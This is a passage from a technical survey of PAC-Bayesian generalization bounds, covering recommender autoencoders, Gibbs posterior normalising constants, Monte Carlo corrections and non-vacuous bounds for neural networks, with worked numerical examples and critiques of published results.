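Guo and colleagues extend the exact formula to predictors with several outputs, whose errors may be correlated. The error is a vector whose covariance matrix Σ depends on the weights. If the inputs have mean zero, the exponent λv becomes λ times the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, and the denominator becomes the product of (1 + 2λη/n)^(n/2) over the eigenvalues η. They also state a version of Shalaeva's replacement with the sum of the squared eigenvalues in place of v².

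That version fails when the inputs do not have mean zero, because one step of the proof reverses an inequality. For a single output whose error has mean 3 and variance 1, with λ = 10 and n = 10,000, the exact Ψ is 0.19, but the supposed upper bound is 0.02. Adding 2λ²μᵀΣμ/n, where μ is the mean of the error vector, corrects the formula and raises the bound to 0.20. The exact formula and the convergence condition do not rely on the faulty step.

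When the inputs depend on one another, as in a time series, the sum of the squared errors is no longer a chi-squared variable. Shalaeva and colleagues therefore replace v in the denominator with the smaller quantity κσ‖w* − w‖² + σe², where κσ is the smallest eigenvalue of the joint covariance matrix of all n inputs. The resulting limit on Ψ decreases with n but not to zero. For example, if each input is half the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, scaled so that the inputs have variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue approaches 1/3 as n grows. For a predictor with (w* − w)² = 0.5 and σe² = 0.5, the limit on Ψ divided by λ then tends to 0.33, a third of the true risk. The empirical risk still converges to the true risk under mild conditions, so the remaining 0.33 comes from replacing v.

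*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) treats a broader class of time series, in which the learner sees only some effects of a hidden state. Its bounds also require λ to be below the number of observations divided by 32 times a constant of the loss. It uses truncation for unbounded data.

### A bound for recommender systems

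The data for a recommender system can be a table of zeros and ones, where 1 means that a user has watched, rated or played an item. A linear autoencoder is a square matrix W with one row and one column per item. A user's score for item i is the sum of the user's entries weighted by row i of W, and the system recommends the items with the highest scores.

EASE, which Harald Steck published in 2019, is a widely used model of this kind. It minimises the squared error in reconstructing the table, plus γ times the sum of the squared weights, with the diagonal of W fixed at zero. As *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) explains, this constraint rules out the trivial identity solution, in which every item predicts only itself.

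To test such a model, Guo and colleagues hide each of a user's ones with probability ½. The remaining ones form the input x and the hidden ones form the target y. The loss for one user is ‖y − Wx‖², the squared error summed over all items. The usual evaluation counts only hidden items, but this loss also penalises high scores for items that the user ignored or that the input already contains. The advantage is that the problem becomes a linear regression with as many outputs as inputs.

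The data are not Gaussian, so the chi-squared derivation does not apply. The average of exp(−λr(W)) over samples now depends on the probability of every possible combination of items, and with 26,744 items there are 2^26,744 combinations. Guo and colleagues describe the closed form of Ψ as too complex to derive and drop the empirical risk, as Germain had done. What remains is

Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln of the prior average of exp(λR(W)).

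This expression is much easier to evaluate because the true risk is quadratic in W. The risk depends on the data distribution only through averages of products of two entries, which measure how often each pair of items occurs together for the same user.

### The posterior and the cost of the zero diagonal

The prior makes all weights independent Gaussians with a common variance σ² and centres them on a trained EASE model. The authors restrict the posterior to independent Gaussians too. The sum r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ then has an exact minimiser. The posterior mean is the solution of a ridge regression that pulls the weights towards the prior mean instead of towards zero. The variance of each weight in column j is

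1/(1/σ² + 2λf_j),

where f_j is the fraction of users whose input contains item j. The zero-diagonal constraint adds one correction per row and keeps the solution explicit. Dziugaite and Roy needed random sampling and gradient descent for the corresponding step in their neural networks. For a linear model even the unrestricted Gibbs posterior is Gaussian, with correlated weights within each row.

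Evaluating the moment replacement takes more computation. Without the zero-diagonal constraint, every row of W leads to the same d × d matrix, where d is now the number of items. One eigenvalue decomposition is then enough for all rows and takes on the order of d³ operations. With the constraint, row i lacks its i-th weight, so each row has a different matrix, and decomposing all d of them takes on the order of d⁴ operations. For 26,744 items, d³ is about 2 × 10¹³ and d⁴ about 5 × 10¹⁷.

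Guo and colleagues prove that the unconstrained average is an upper bound on the constrained one, provided λ is small enough for the unconstrained average to be finite. They compare the eigenvalues of the two matrices, but a shorter argument works when the prior mean has a zero diagonal. The unconstrained prior is then the constrained prior plus random noise of mean zero on the diagonal weights. The function exp(λR(W)) is convex in W, and adding noise of mean zero cannot lower the average of a convex function. A user can therefore compute the unconstrained average instead, which takes on the order of d³ operations.

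The extra noise from this replacement raises the average risk by less than 0.001 in their experiment. The replacement can also be avoided, because one matrix inversion gives the exact constrained value for all rows, again in order d³ operations. The constrained average for row i needs the determinant of a matrix M without its i-th row and column, which equals the determinant of M times the i-th diagonal entry of M⁻¹. A similar identity gives the exponent.

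### Where the reported numbers come from

The experiment used film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and song plays from MSD, all public datasets. Guo and colleagues trained EASE on 70% of the users and computed the bound on the other 30%, with σ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and the ten values 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 for λ. They covered the ten values with a union bound, so the logarithm is ln(10/0.01) = 6.9.

For MovieLens and γ = 50, the reported true risk is 61.66 and the bound is 128.66. At λ = 512 the bound consists of the following parts:

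- the empirical risk, 66.99
- the moment replacement, 31,571.14/512 = 61.66
- the KL divergence and the logarithm, (0.28 + 6.9)/512 = 0.014

The moment replacement equals the true risk to two decimals, and the reason is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so

(1/λ)·ln of the prior average of exp(λR(W)) ≥ the prior average of R(W).

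The bound is therefore at least the empirical risk of the posterior plus the average true risk of the prior. In this experiment the posterior is almost identical to the prior. Since 1/σ² is a million and 2λf_j is at most 1,024, the sample reduces each variance by at most 0.1%, so the KL divergence is only 0.28 for a matrix with 715 million weights. The two distributions have nearly the same risk, so the bound must be close to twice the true risk.

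The paper calls its bound tight because it is always less than three times the true risk, compared with up to ten times for Dziugaite and Roy's neural networks. Across the paper's three datasets and seven values of γ, the ratio of the bound to the true risk lies between 2.0 and 2.1. A ratio this stable reflects the replacement and is little evidence about the models. Dziugaite and Roy computed their bounds without knowing the data distribution, so the two factors are not comparable.

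A bound of twice the risk is also a weak guarantee here. A MovieLens user has 144 interactions on average (the paper lists 2,000,263 interactions in total, but the dataset has 20,000,263). The test hides half of each user's interactions, so a model that predicts zero for every item has a risk of about 72. The bound of 128.66 is far above the risk of predicting zero, and the same is true for the other two datasets.

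| Dataset, γ = 50 | True risk | Risk of predicting zero | Reported bound | kl bound, clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 61.66 | 72.2 | 128.66 | 102 |
| Netflix | 87.22 | 104.6 | 178.11 | 108 |
| MSD | 15.96 | 16.5 | 32.60 | 25 |

The best λ was 512, the last value in the grid. A longer grid would hardly have helped, because the part of the bound that λ divides directly is only 0.014, and the moment replacement divided by λ can only rise as λ grows.

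### What the method needs to know

The replacement requires the population's second moments, meaning the true frequencies with which pairs of items occur together. Anyone who has these can compute the true risk directly, without the bound, and the paper's algorithm does so, returning the true risk next to the bound.

Guo and colleagues' method works when the sample comes from a larger, fixed dataset that is fully known. They call this assumption "rather restrictive", since real data keep arriving and such a dataset may not exist. They claim only that the bound is computable in some restricted settings.

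In the experiment the known population appears to be the whole dataset, including the users in EASE's training set. That would explain why the empirical risk on the test users, 66.99, is higher than the true risk of 61.66. If so, the average risk on the training users is about 59.4. This would also violate the theorem's condition that the prior be independent of the sample, because the training users, who determine the prior's centre, are exactly the members of the population who are not in the test sample. In these numbers the dependence raises the empirical risk, so it has not made the bound too small.

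The paper rejects an empirical bound for two reasons. Empirical bounds require a bounded loss, but the squared error is unbounded because W is. The paper also claims that every bound for unbounded losses is by nature an oracle bound, though the logistic example above is a counterexample. For the autoencoder, clipping every score to the interval from 0 to 1 bounds the loss for one user by d and cannot increase the squared error. The rescaled kl bound then applies to the same posterior, with the unclipped empirical risk as an upper limit on the clipped one.

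The last column of the table gives the bounds for n equal to 30% of the users and δ = 0.01. They are lower than the reported bounds on all three datasets and use only the sample, the posterior and the prior. They apply to new users from the same source, assuming users are independent. They are still too loose to show that the models beat predicting zero for every item, although the Netflix bound comes close. They are loose partly because they allow for a user whose loss is as large as d, which is 26,744 for MovieLens. A bound that uses the sample variance would probably be tighter if few users have losses near that value.

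Guo and colleagues propose their bound as a diagnostic for comparing trained models, and say it does not directly guide training or the choice of settings. As γ rises from 50 to 5,000 on MovieLens, the bound falls from 128.66 to 118.91 and NDCG@100, a measure of how well the first 100 recommendations are ordered, rises from 0.434 to 0.451. The agreement is imperfect on MSD, where the bound is lowest at γ = 1,000 but NDCG@100 and Recall@50 (roughly the share of hidden items among the top 50 recommendations) are highest at γ = 500.

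The empirical risk on the test users would support nearly the same comparison without any knowledge of the population. On MovieLens it falls from 66.99 at γ = 50 to 60.23 at γ = 2,000. The explicit posterior and its KL divergence are more reusable, since a user can put both into an empirical bound such as the kl bound with clipped scores.

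## Computing the posterior's error and its distance from the prior

After replacing the moment term with a computable bound and choosing λ, the user still has to compute the posterior's average empirical risk r(ρ) and its divergence KL(ρ‖π) from the prior. How hard these are to compute depends on the chosen posterior.

### The Gibbs posterior and its normalising constant

The proof that the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound for fixed λ uses the identity from the change of measure, with φ(h) = −λr(h). The reweighted distribution τ is then the Gibbs posterior. Let G be its normalising constant, the average of exp(−λr(h)) over the prior. The identity becomes

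KL(ρ‖τ) = KL(ρ‖π) + λr(ρ) + ln G,

and dividing by λ and rearranging gives

r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = ln(1/G)/λ + KL(ρ‖τ)/λ.

The left side is the part of the bound that depends on ρ. On the right, only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero when ρ = τ and positive otherwise. The left side therefore has its minimum, ln(1/G)/λ, at ρ = τ, and for any other posterior it is larger by exactly KL(ρ‖τ)/λ. Banerjee and Montúfar take this identity from earlier work by Tong Zhang.

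For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's form of the bound for the Gibbs posterior is therefore

R(τ) ≤ (ln(1/G) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n),

and G is the only quantity left to compute. Suppose the prior gives weight e⁻²⁰⁰ to predictors with an empirical risk of 0.02 and the rest of its weight to predictors with a risk of 0.5. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 4,030, the Gibbs posterior puts practically all its weight on the good predictors, so its divergence from the prior is 200, as in the running example. Then ln(1/G) = 200 + 0.02 × 4,030 = 280.6, and the bound is 0.121.

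This calculation works only because we know how the prior spreads its weight. For a neural network, the obvious way to estimate G is to draw predictors from the prior and average exp(−λr(h)). In the example, finding a single good predictor would take about 10⁸⁷ draws. A million draws would almost certainly all have a risk of 0.5, giving an estimated bound of 0.55. Underestimating G in this way is harmless because it makes the bound too large, but overestimating G is dangerous because it makes the bound too small.

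### Estimating the constant

*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) uses prior draws to certify controllers for systems with random disturbances. The sample consists of recorded disturbances, and the loss is the cost of a run, transformed to lie in a bounded range. The paper guards against an overestimate of G with McDiarmid's inequality, which adds a correction containing exp(λC)/N for N draws. This correction is too large to be useful. With C = 1, δ = 0.2 and 8 recorded disturbances, the paper's rule for λ gives about 10, and a million draws give a correction of 2.2 to a cost that cannot exceed 1. With 512 disturbances, λ is 81 and the correction exceeds 700.

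Markov's inequality gives a much smaller correction. The average of the N exponentials is a positive estimate of G with expected value G, so it exceeds G/δ′ with probability at most δ′. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ′, ln(1/G) is at most the value computed from this estimate plus ln(1/δ′). In the two cases above, this adds 0.16 and 0.02 to the bound, regardless of the number of draws. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) contains this argument and a warning that such estimates often fall far below the true value and are occasionally extremely large.

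More draws help only if some reach the good predictors. Annealed importance sampling moves each draw gradually from the prior towards the Gibbs posterior through intermediate distributions and gives it a weight that accounts for the moves. As *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) explains, the estimate is also positive and correct on average, so the same ln(1/δ′) correction applies.

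Another method uses an integral. The derivative of ln(1/G) with respect to λ is the average empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior for that λ, and ln(1/G) is zero at λ = 0. So

ln(1/G) = the integral, for γ from 0 to λ, of r(τ_γ),

where τ_γ is the Gibbs posterior with parameter γ. Physicists call this thermodynamic integration. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, applied it to small neural networks. They sampled from a series of Gibbs posteriors with a Markov chain that follows the gradient of the loss, and summed the average risks.

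The derivative of r(τ_γ) with respect to γ is minus the variance of r(h) under τ_γ, so the curve never rises. Rectangles whose height is the risk at the left end of each step therefore overestimate the integral, which keeps the bound valid. The trapezium rule can underestimate the integral, because the curve need not be convex. Ujváry and colleagues use this rule and argue that the curve is convex, but their proof multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. In the example above, the risk stays at 0.5 until γ is about 417 and then drops to 0.02. With nine equal steps, the rectangles give 295, slightly more than the true 280.6, but the trapezium rule gives 188, and the resulting bound is 0.098 instead of 0.121.

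Some researchers analyse G mathematically instead of computing it. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) uses the fact that, for any threshold t, G is at least exp(−λt) times the prior probability of an empirical risk of t or less. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) analyses an integral of this kind for matrix completion and for neural networks. It uses singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many parameter settings describe the same predictor. *Position* (2025) discusses a bound by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis for posteriors restricted to functions that fit the sample perfectly. The normalising constant is then the prior probability of fitting the sample, which they take from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. For a network of finite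 width, that value is an approximation, so the resulting bound is not certified.

### What a certificate for the Gibbs posterior requires

Even with a reliable value of G, the bound covers only predictors drawn from the exact Gibbs posterior. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) learn models of physical systems from data recorded while a controller is running. They approximate the Gibbs posterior with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of parameter settings, called particles, towards regions of high density. The user then deploys one of these particles, although the theorem applies to a draw from the exact posterior.

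The gap can matter even when the approximation is good. If the sampler's distribution has a KL divergence of 0.02 from the Gibbs posterior and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality allows their average risks to differ by up to 0.1. The user also cannot apply the theorem to the particles themselves, because a distribution on finitely many points has infinite divergence from a continuous prior.

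*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* derives a bound that accounts for this gap. The bound adds the divergence of the sampler's distribution from the Gibbs posterior and a term for the sampling errors along the thermodynamic integral. Convergence theory gives upper limits on both, but these limits contain constants that nobody can estimate in practice. Even with those constants set to 1, the smallest network in the paper's experiments, with 392,500 weights, would need step sizes of about 10⁻⁷.

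The paper therefore calibrates its estimate of the divergence. It trains the same network on the same images with random labels, where the true error for two classes is ½, and finds the smallest multiplier for the estimated divergence at which the bound reaches ½. It then multiplies the estimate for the real labels by this factor. In one comparison with 8,000 images, the factor was 0.77 for handwritten digits and 0.89 for photographs.

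The calibration errs by making the divergence, and therefore the bound, too small. On random labels, a bound computed with the true divergence must be at least ½ on most samples, so the true divergence is at least as large as the calibrated one. If the same ratio holds for the real labels, as the paper assumes, the calibrated value is also too small for them, unless the PAC-Bayes bound is exactly tight. The calibrated bounds were above the test error in every case the paper reports, so they may be good predictions, but they have no proven confidence level.

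The user can reliably avoid this problem in two ways. With very few parameters, the user can define the prior on a grid of points, so that G is a finite sum. Boroujeni and colleagues use such a grid for a controller with two parameters, although they treat it as an approximation to a continuous prior. With more parameters, the user can replace the exact Gibbs posterior with a distribution whose density is known and apply the theorem to that distribution. Boroujeni and colleagues also use normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible functions. A flow has an explicit density, so the user can estimate its divergence from the prior by averaging over samples from the flow.

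### Gaussian posteriors and training on the bound

Most users choose a Gaussian posterior instead, usually with independent weights. By the identity above, this restriction raises the bound by exactly KL(ρ‖τ)/λ for the best Gaussian ρ, so the bound is looser but still valid. Alquier shows that for losses that change at a limited rate with the parameters, the best Gaussian satisfies the same explicit upper limit as the Gibbs posterior. Their bounds may still differ, since the limit may be loose for both.

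Ujváry and colleagues measured the difference on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with odd and even digits as the two classes. The Gaussian posterior had an empirical error of 9.6%, a divergence of 0.0105 per example and a bound of 16.4%. The Gibbs posterior had almost twice the divergence but an error of 4.0%, and its estimated bound was 10.8%. With ten classes, the bounds were 20.7% for the Gaussian posterior and 17.6% for the Gibbs posterior. The Gibbs figures depend on the trapezium rule and on the convergence of the Markov chains, so the true differences may be smaller.

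The user finds a good Gaussian by gradient descent on the bound itself. With Hoeffding's form, the quantity to minimise is r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. Let the posterior have mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ for weight i, and let the prior have mean 0 and variance σ². Each training step then has four parts:

- Draw a standard Gaussian number εᵢ for every weight and set wᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢεᵢ.
- Compute the gradient g of the loss at w on a batch of examples.
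- Use gᵢ as the gradient for mᵢ, and gᵢεᵢ as the gradient for sᵢ.
- Add the gradient of the KL term, which is mᵢ/(λσ²) for the mean and (sᵢ/σ² − 1/sᵢ)/λ for the standard deviation.

Writing w in this way, known as the reparameterisation trick, lets the gradient pass through the random draw. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) suggests the same combination of Gaussian distributions, a closed-form KL divergence and reparameterised sampling.

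The term −1/sᵢ stops the spread from shrinking to zero. If the loss has curvature k in the direction of weight i, the two forces balance at

sᵢ² = 1/(1/σ² + λk).

With σ² = 1 and λ = 4,030, a weight with k = 0.01 has a variance of 0.024. A weight that does not affect the loss keeps the prior's variance and adds nothing to the divergence. Training on the bound therefore favours solutions where many weights can vary without raising the loss.

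This method can't minimise the 0–1 loss directly, because the gradient of that loss is zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute, called a surrogate loss, is the cross-entropy. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Dividing the cross-entropy by ln 2 therefore gives an upper bound on the 0–1 loss. Because the cross-entropy is unbounded, Ujváry and colleagues train with a bounded version of it. The surrogate is needed only for training, so the user can compute r(ρ) for the finished posterior with the 0–1 loss, and the certificate then applies to the error rate.

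A two-class linear classifier needs no surrogate. If the weights w are Gaussian with mean m and variance s² in every direction, then w·x is Gaussian with mean m·x and standard deviation s‖x‖. For an example x with label y = ±1, the probability of an error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −y(m·x)/(s‖x‖). Averaging this probability over the examples gives r(ρ) exactly, with a useful gradient.

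### When each risk evaluation is expensive

Gradient descent on the bound may take many thousands of evaluations of r(h), which is impractical if each one requires solving a difficult system of differential equations, as in a model of a biochemical digester. *Learning via Surrogate PAC-Bayes* (Picard-Weibel, Moscoviz and Guedj, 2024), which studies such a model, replaces the empirical risk with a simple function fitted to it, optimises the bound for that function, and repeats.

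The method works because the bound depends on the empirical risk only through its posterior average. If the posterior has a parameter θ, the derivative of r(ρ) with respect to θ is the posterior average of the product of r(h) and the derivative of ln ρ(h). For a Gaussian over one weight w, the derivatives of ln ρ are linear combinations of 1, w and w². The method fits a quadratic f(w) = aw² + bw + c to the risk by least squares, weighted by the current posterior. The residual r − f then has a posterior average of zero when multiplied by 1, w or w², so replacing r with f changes neither the posterior average of the risk nor its gradient.

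The λ form of the bound has an explicit formula for the next posterior, because the Gibbs posterior for a quadratic risk and a Gaussian prior is itself Gaussian. If the prior has mean 0 and variance σ², the posterior's variance is 1/(1/σ² + 2λa) and its mean is −λb times that variance. For σ² = 1, λ = 100, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the variance is 1/101 and the mean is 0.495. With the same σ² and λ but a = −0.01, the formula gives a negative variance, so the algorithm needs a safeguard near a local maximum of the risk.

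Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the original bound is a fixed point of the procedure and that each step starts in a direction that lowers the bound, but not that the procedure reaches the minimum. They recommend it for models with fewer than a few hundred parameters. To save evaluations, they also reuse the ones from earlier rounds, weighting each by the posterior probability of the region closest to it. These points are not independent draws from the final posterior, so the certificate needs fresh draws.

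### Correcting the estimate of the posterior's risk

Suppose the user estimates r(ρ) by the mean empirical risk of m independent draws from ρ. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ′, the Hoeffding correction is √(ln(1/δ′)/(2m)). With δ′ = 0.01, the correction is 0.048 for m = 1,000, as given earlier, and 0.0039 for m = 150,000. The table below uses the two-sided form, which also limits overestimates. This form replaces ln(1/δ′) with ln(2/δ′), which raises the corrections to 0.0515 and 0.0042.

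The binary kl divergence gives a smaller correction when the error rate is low. Langford and Caruana showed in 2001 that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the kl divergence between the mean of the draws and r(ρ) is at most ln(2/δ′)/m. The user inverts this by bisection to get an upper limit on r(ρ), puts that limit into the kl bound, and inverts again. The confidence parameter has to cover both steps, so the table splits a total δ of 0.05 into 0.04 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.01 for the draws. The mean of the draws is 0.02, and the other values come from the running example.

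| Draws | Limit on r(ρ), Hoeffding | Bound on R(ρ) | Limit on r(ρ), binary kl | Bound on R(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0715 | 0.1359 | 0.0379 | 0.0902 |
| 10,000 | 0.0363 | 0.0877 | 0.0249 | 0.0706 |
| 150,000 | 0.0242 | 0.0695 | 0.0212 | 0.0647 |

If r(ρ) were known exactly, the bound would be 0.0627. Splitting δ barely affects the bound, because ln(1/0.04) is only 0.22 larger than ln(1/0.05) and the complexity term is about 208. Most of the increase above 0.0627 comes from having too few draws.

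The corrections in the table hold however much r(h) varies from draw to draw. When every draw is tested on the whole sample, r(h) often varies little, and the empirical Bernstein inequality can then give a tighter bound. With a standard deviation of 0.002 and 10,000 draws, it bounds r(ρ) by 0.0213, which is nearly as tight as the kl correction with 150,000 draws. Alternatively, the user can test each draw on a single randomly chosen example. The Hoeffding and kl corrections stay the same, because the loss on one random example also has mean r(ρ) and lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples, 150,000 draws then take 150,000 predictions instead of 1.5 billion, though each prediction needs freshly drawn weights.

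The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all posteriors at once, but the Monte Carlo correction holds only for the posterior the draws came from. Someone who estimates the bound for 20 stages of training and reports the smallest has to divide δ′ by 20. A simpler method is to choose the stage with one set of draws and compute the certificate with a new set.

The correction also assumes independent samples, which a Markov chain does not produce. Ujváry and colleagues keep only 1,000 to 3,000 of 19,800 chain samples to reduce the correlation between them, but acknowledge that uncorrelated samples need not be independent.

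### From a random predictor to a fixed one

The bound so far concerns a predictor drawn afresh from ρ for each use, while most users want to deploy one fixed predictor. For classification, one option is the majority vote, which returns the label with the most posterior weight. If the vote is wrong on an example, at most half of the posterior's weight can be on the correct label. The random predictor then errs on that example with probability at least ½, so

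R(majority vote) ≤ 2R(ρ).

In the running example this gives 0.125. The vote is often more accurate than the random predictor because individual errors tend to cancel, but the factor of 2 does not reflect this.

A tighter analysis uses the probability that two independently drawn predictors both err on the same example. The vote's risk is at most four times this probability, which follows from applying Markov's inequality to the square of the total weight of the predictors that err. Andrés Masegosa and co-authors developed such bounds in 2020. If the random predictor errs 6% of the time and the errors of different predictors are independent, the bound on the vote's risk is 1.4% instead of 12%. But a PAC-Bayes bound for pairs of predictors contains twice the KL divergence. In the running example, even if two predictors err together on only 0.2% of the sample, the bound on the vote's risk is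 0.19, which is worse than 0.125.

Another option is Alquier's single-draw bound, also called a disintegrated bound, with the logarithm of the density ratio at the drawn predictor in place of the KL divergence. Meroi and colleagues and Boroujeni and colleagues both use it, since an engineer installs one model or one controller. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same variance σ² in each direction and means 0 and m, this logarithm equals

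‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (m·ε)/σ,

where ε is the standard Gaussian vector behind the draw. The first term is the KL divergence, and the second has mean zero and standard deviation √(2KL(ρ‖π)). For a divergence of 200 the logarithm is typically between 180 and 220. The single-draw version of the kl bound is then between 0.060 and 0.065 if the drawn predictor errs on 2% of the sample.

One pass through the sample gives the exact empirical risk of a single fixed predictor, so no Monte Carlo correction is necessary. But the guarantee is narrower, because it holds only for one draw and for one rule, fixed in advance, that turns a sample into a posterior. Someone who draws ten predictors and keeps the one with the smallest bound has to compute each bound with δ/10.

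For the Gibbs posterior, the logarithm of the density ratio is ln(1/G) − λr(h), so the empirical risk cancels and the λ form gives the same value for every draw. Meroi and colleagues set λ = √(8n·ln(1/δ))/C, which they derive by replacing ln(1/G)/λ with its largest possible value. This λ would also be the best choice if the divergence were zero, so it is too small if good predictors are rare under the prior. In the example with prior weight e⁻²⁰⁰, the rule gives λ = 490 and a bound of 0.44, whereas λ = 4,030 gives a bound of 0.121.

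A third choice is to deploy the predictor at the posterior mean w̄, which for a Gaussian posterior is the trained network without noise. The older way to bound its error uses margins. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose random noise in the weights changes every score by less than γ/4. Margins then change by less than γ/2, so an example that w̄ misclassifies has a margin below γ/2 under the noisy weights. In the resulting bound, a sampled example counts as an error if w̄ has a margin of γ or less on it.

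Lemire Paquin and colleagues give a different derivation that starts from an exact identity and applies to other losses. The bound for w̄ has r(w̄) in place of r(ρ), and adds the penalty

(R(w̄) − R(ρ)) − (r(w̄) − r(ρ)),

which is the difference between the effects of removing the noise on the true risk and on the empirical risk. The penalty contains true risks, so it also needs a computable upper limit. For smooth losses, they prove one that holds simultaneously for all Gaussian posteriors with a fixed standard deviation s and a mean no longer than a given length. Half of δ goes to this limit and half to the PAC-Bayes bound.

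The upper bound on the penalty has two terms, both proportional to 1/√n. The first is 8s²b·√(2·ln(8/δ)/n), where s²b is an upper bound on how much the noise can change the average loss on any example. For s = 0.1, b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.0025. The second depends on the curvature of the network's outputs as a function of the weights, which the user can measure on the sample. It also contains an absolute constant whose value the theorem doesn't give, so computing this term requires tracing the constant through the proof.

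The 0–1 loss is not smooth, so the theorem does not apply directly. A user can certify the cross-entropy instead and divide the result by ln 2 to bound the error rate. Reducing s shrinks the penalty but raises the KL divergence. If s is already much smaller than the prior's standard deviation, halving s divides the 0.0025 penalty by four and adds about 0.69 to the divergence for every parameter, or 690 for a network with a thousand weights.

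## Bounds for neural networks, from small image classifiers to language models

For a neural network, the KL divergence usually accounts for nearly all of the gap between the empirical risk and the bound. Some researchers keep a Gaussian posterior and reduce the divergence by moving the centre of the prior closer to the trained weights. Others compress the network and use the length of the compressed file in place of the KL divergence.

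### Gaussian noise around a trained network

In 2001 Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. After training, they measured how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose by about 1%, and set the posterior's variances accordingly. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) explain in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* why this fails for large networks, where changing any one weight often has no noticeable effect. They instead adjusted all the posterior's means and variances together by gradient descent on the bound.

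They used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and reduced it to two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They first trained ordinary networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images. Starting from the trained weights, they then optimised the bound for another 200,000 steps. The training objective and the reported bound use different replacements:

| Quantity | During training | In the reported bound |
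|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | Logistic loss divided by ln 2 | 0–1 loss |
| Average over the posterior | One random draw per step | 150,000 draws plus a correction |
| Upper inverse of kl | r + √(B/2), from Pinsker's inequality | Numerical inversion |
| Prior's variance | Any value below 0.1 | A value from a fixed grid with steps of 1% |

The bounds lie between 0.161 and 0.223, and they hold with probability 0.965. The randomised networks misclassify 3.2% to 3.5% of the test images. Dziugaite and Roy believed these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

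The network with the smallest bound has 471,000 weights and one hidden layer of 600 units. Its randomised version misclassifies 2.8% of the training images, and its KL divergence is 5,144, or 0.094 per example. Removing the divergence from the formula would lower the bound to about 0.033, and using Pinsker's inequality instead of numerical inversion would raise it to 0.245.

When they trained the same network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound exceeded 1. No valid bound could have been much below 0.5, because nobody can predict random labels. But gradient descent did not find the bound just above 0.5 that a posterior equal to the prior would have given, since such a posterior has zero divergence and errs about half the time.

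A divergence of 5,144 is 0.011 per weight. It is this small because Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the sample. A prior centred on zero would give a much larger divergence, since the initial weights have a squared length of about 590. If the posterior stays near the trained network and each weight has a variance of exp(−6), or 0.0025, the value at which the optimisation started the prior's variance, then even the best variance for a zero-centred prior gives a divergence of about 96,000. The bound is then about 0.85, which is higher than the error rate of guessing between the two classes.

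Dziugaite and Roy explain the advantage by symmetry. Exchanging two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a prior centred on zero spreads its probability over many equivalent arrangements, while training largely keeps the arrangement set by the initial weights. Symmetry explains only a small part of the advantage for the network above. Its hidden units can be arranged in 600! ways, and correcting for all of them would lower the divergence by at most ln(600!), about 3,240. Most of the 96,000 comes from the distance between zero and the initial weights.

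### Training the prior on part of the data

Random initial weights are still a poor guess at the trained ones. The remedy is to split the sample. The user trains an ordinary network on one part and centres the prior on the result. The posterior may then use all the data, but the bound may count only the examples that played no role in choosing the prior. If the prior takes n₀ of the n examples, the kl bound becomes

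kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√(n − n₀)/δ)) / (n − n₀),

where r(ρ) is the error on the remaining n − n₀ examples. Giving half the data to the prior doubles the weight of everything in the numerator, so it helps only if the numerator falls by more than half. If the prior takes 70% of the data, the numerator has to fall by more than 70%.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. For a four-layer convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, a prior centred on the random initial weights gave a KL divergence of 0.104 per example and a bound of 0.217, which is loose but far from vacuous. With a prior trained on half the data, the divergence fell to 0.0001 per example and the bound to 0.0155. Training the prior this way leaves 30,000 of the 60,000 examples for computing the bound, but at an empirical error of 1.3% and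 with a divergence near zero, that reduction raises the bound by only about 0.001.

| Network and data | Centre of the prior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Random initial weights | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Trained on 50% of the data | 0.010 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 50% of the data | 0.167 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 70% of the data | 0.146 | 0.181 |

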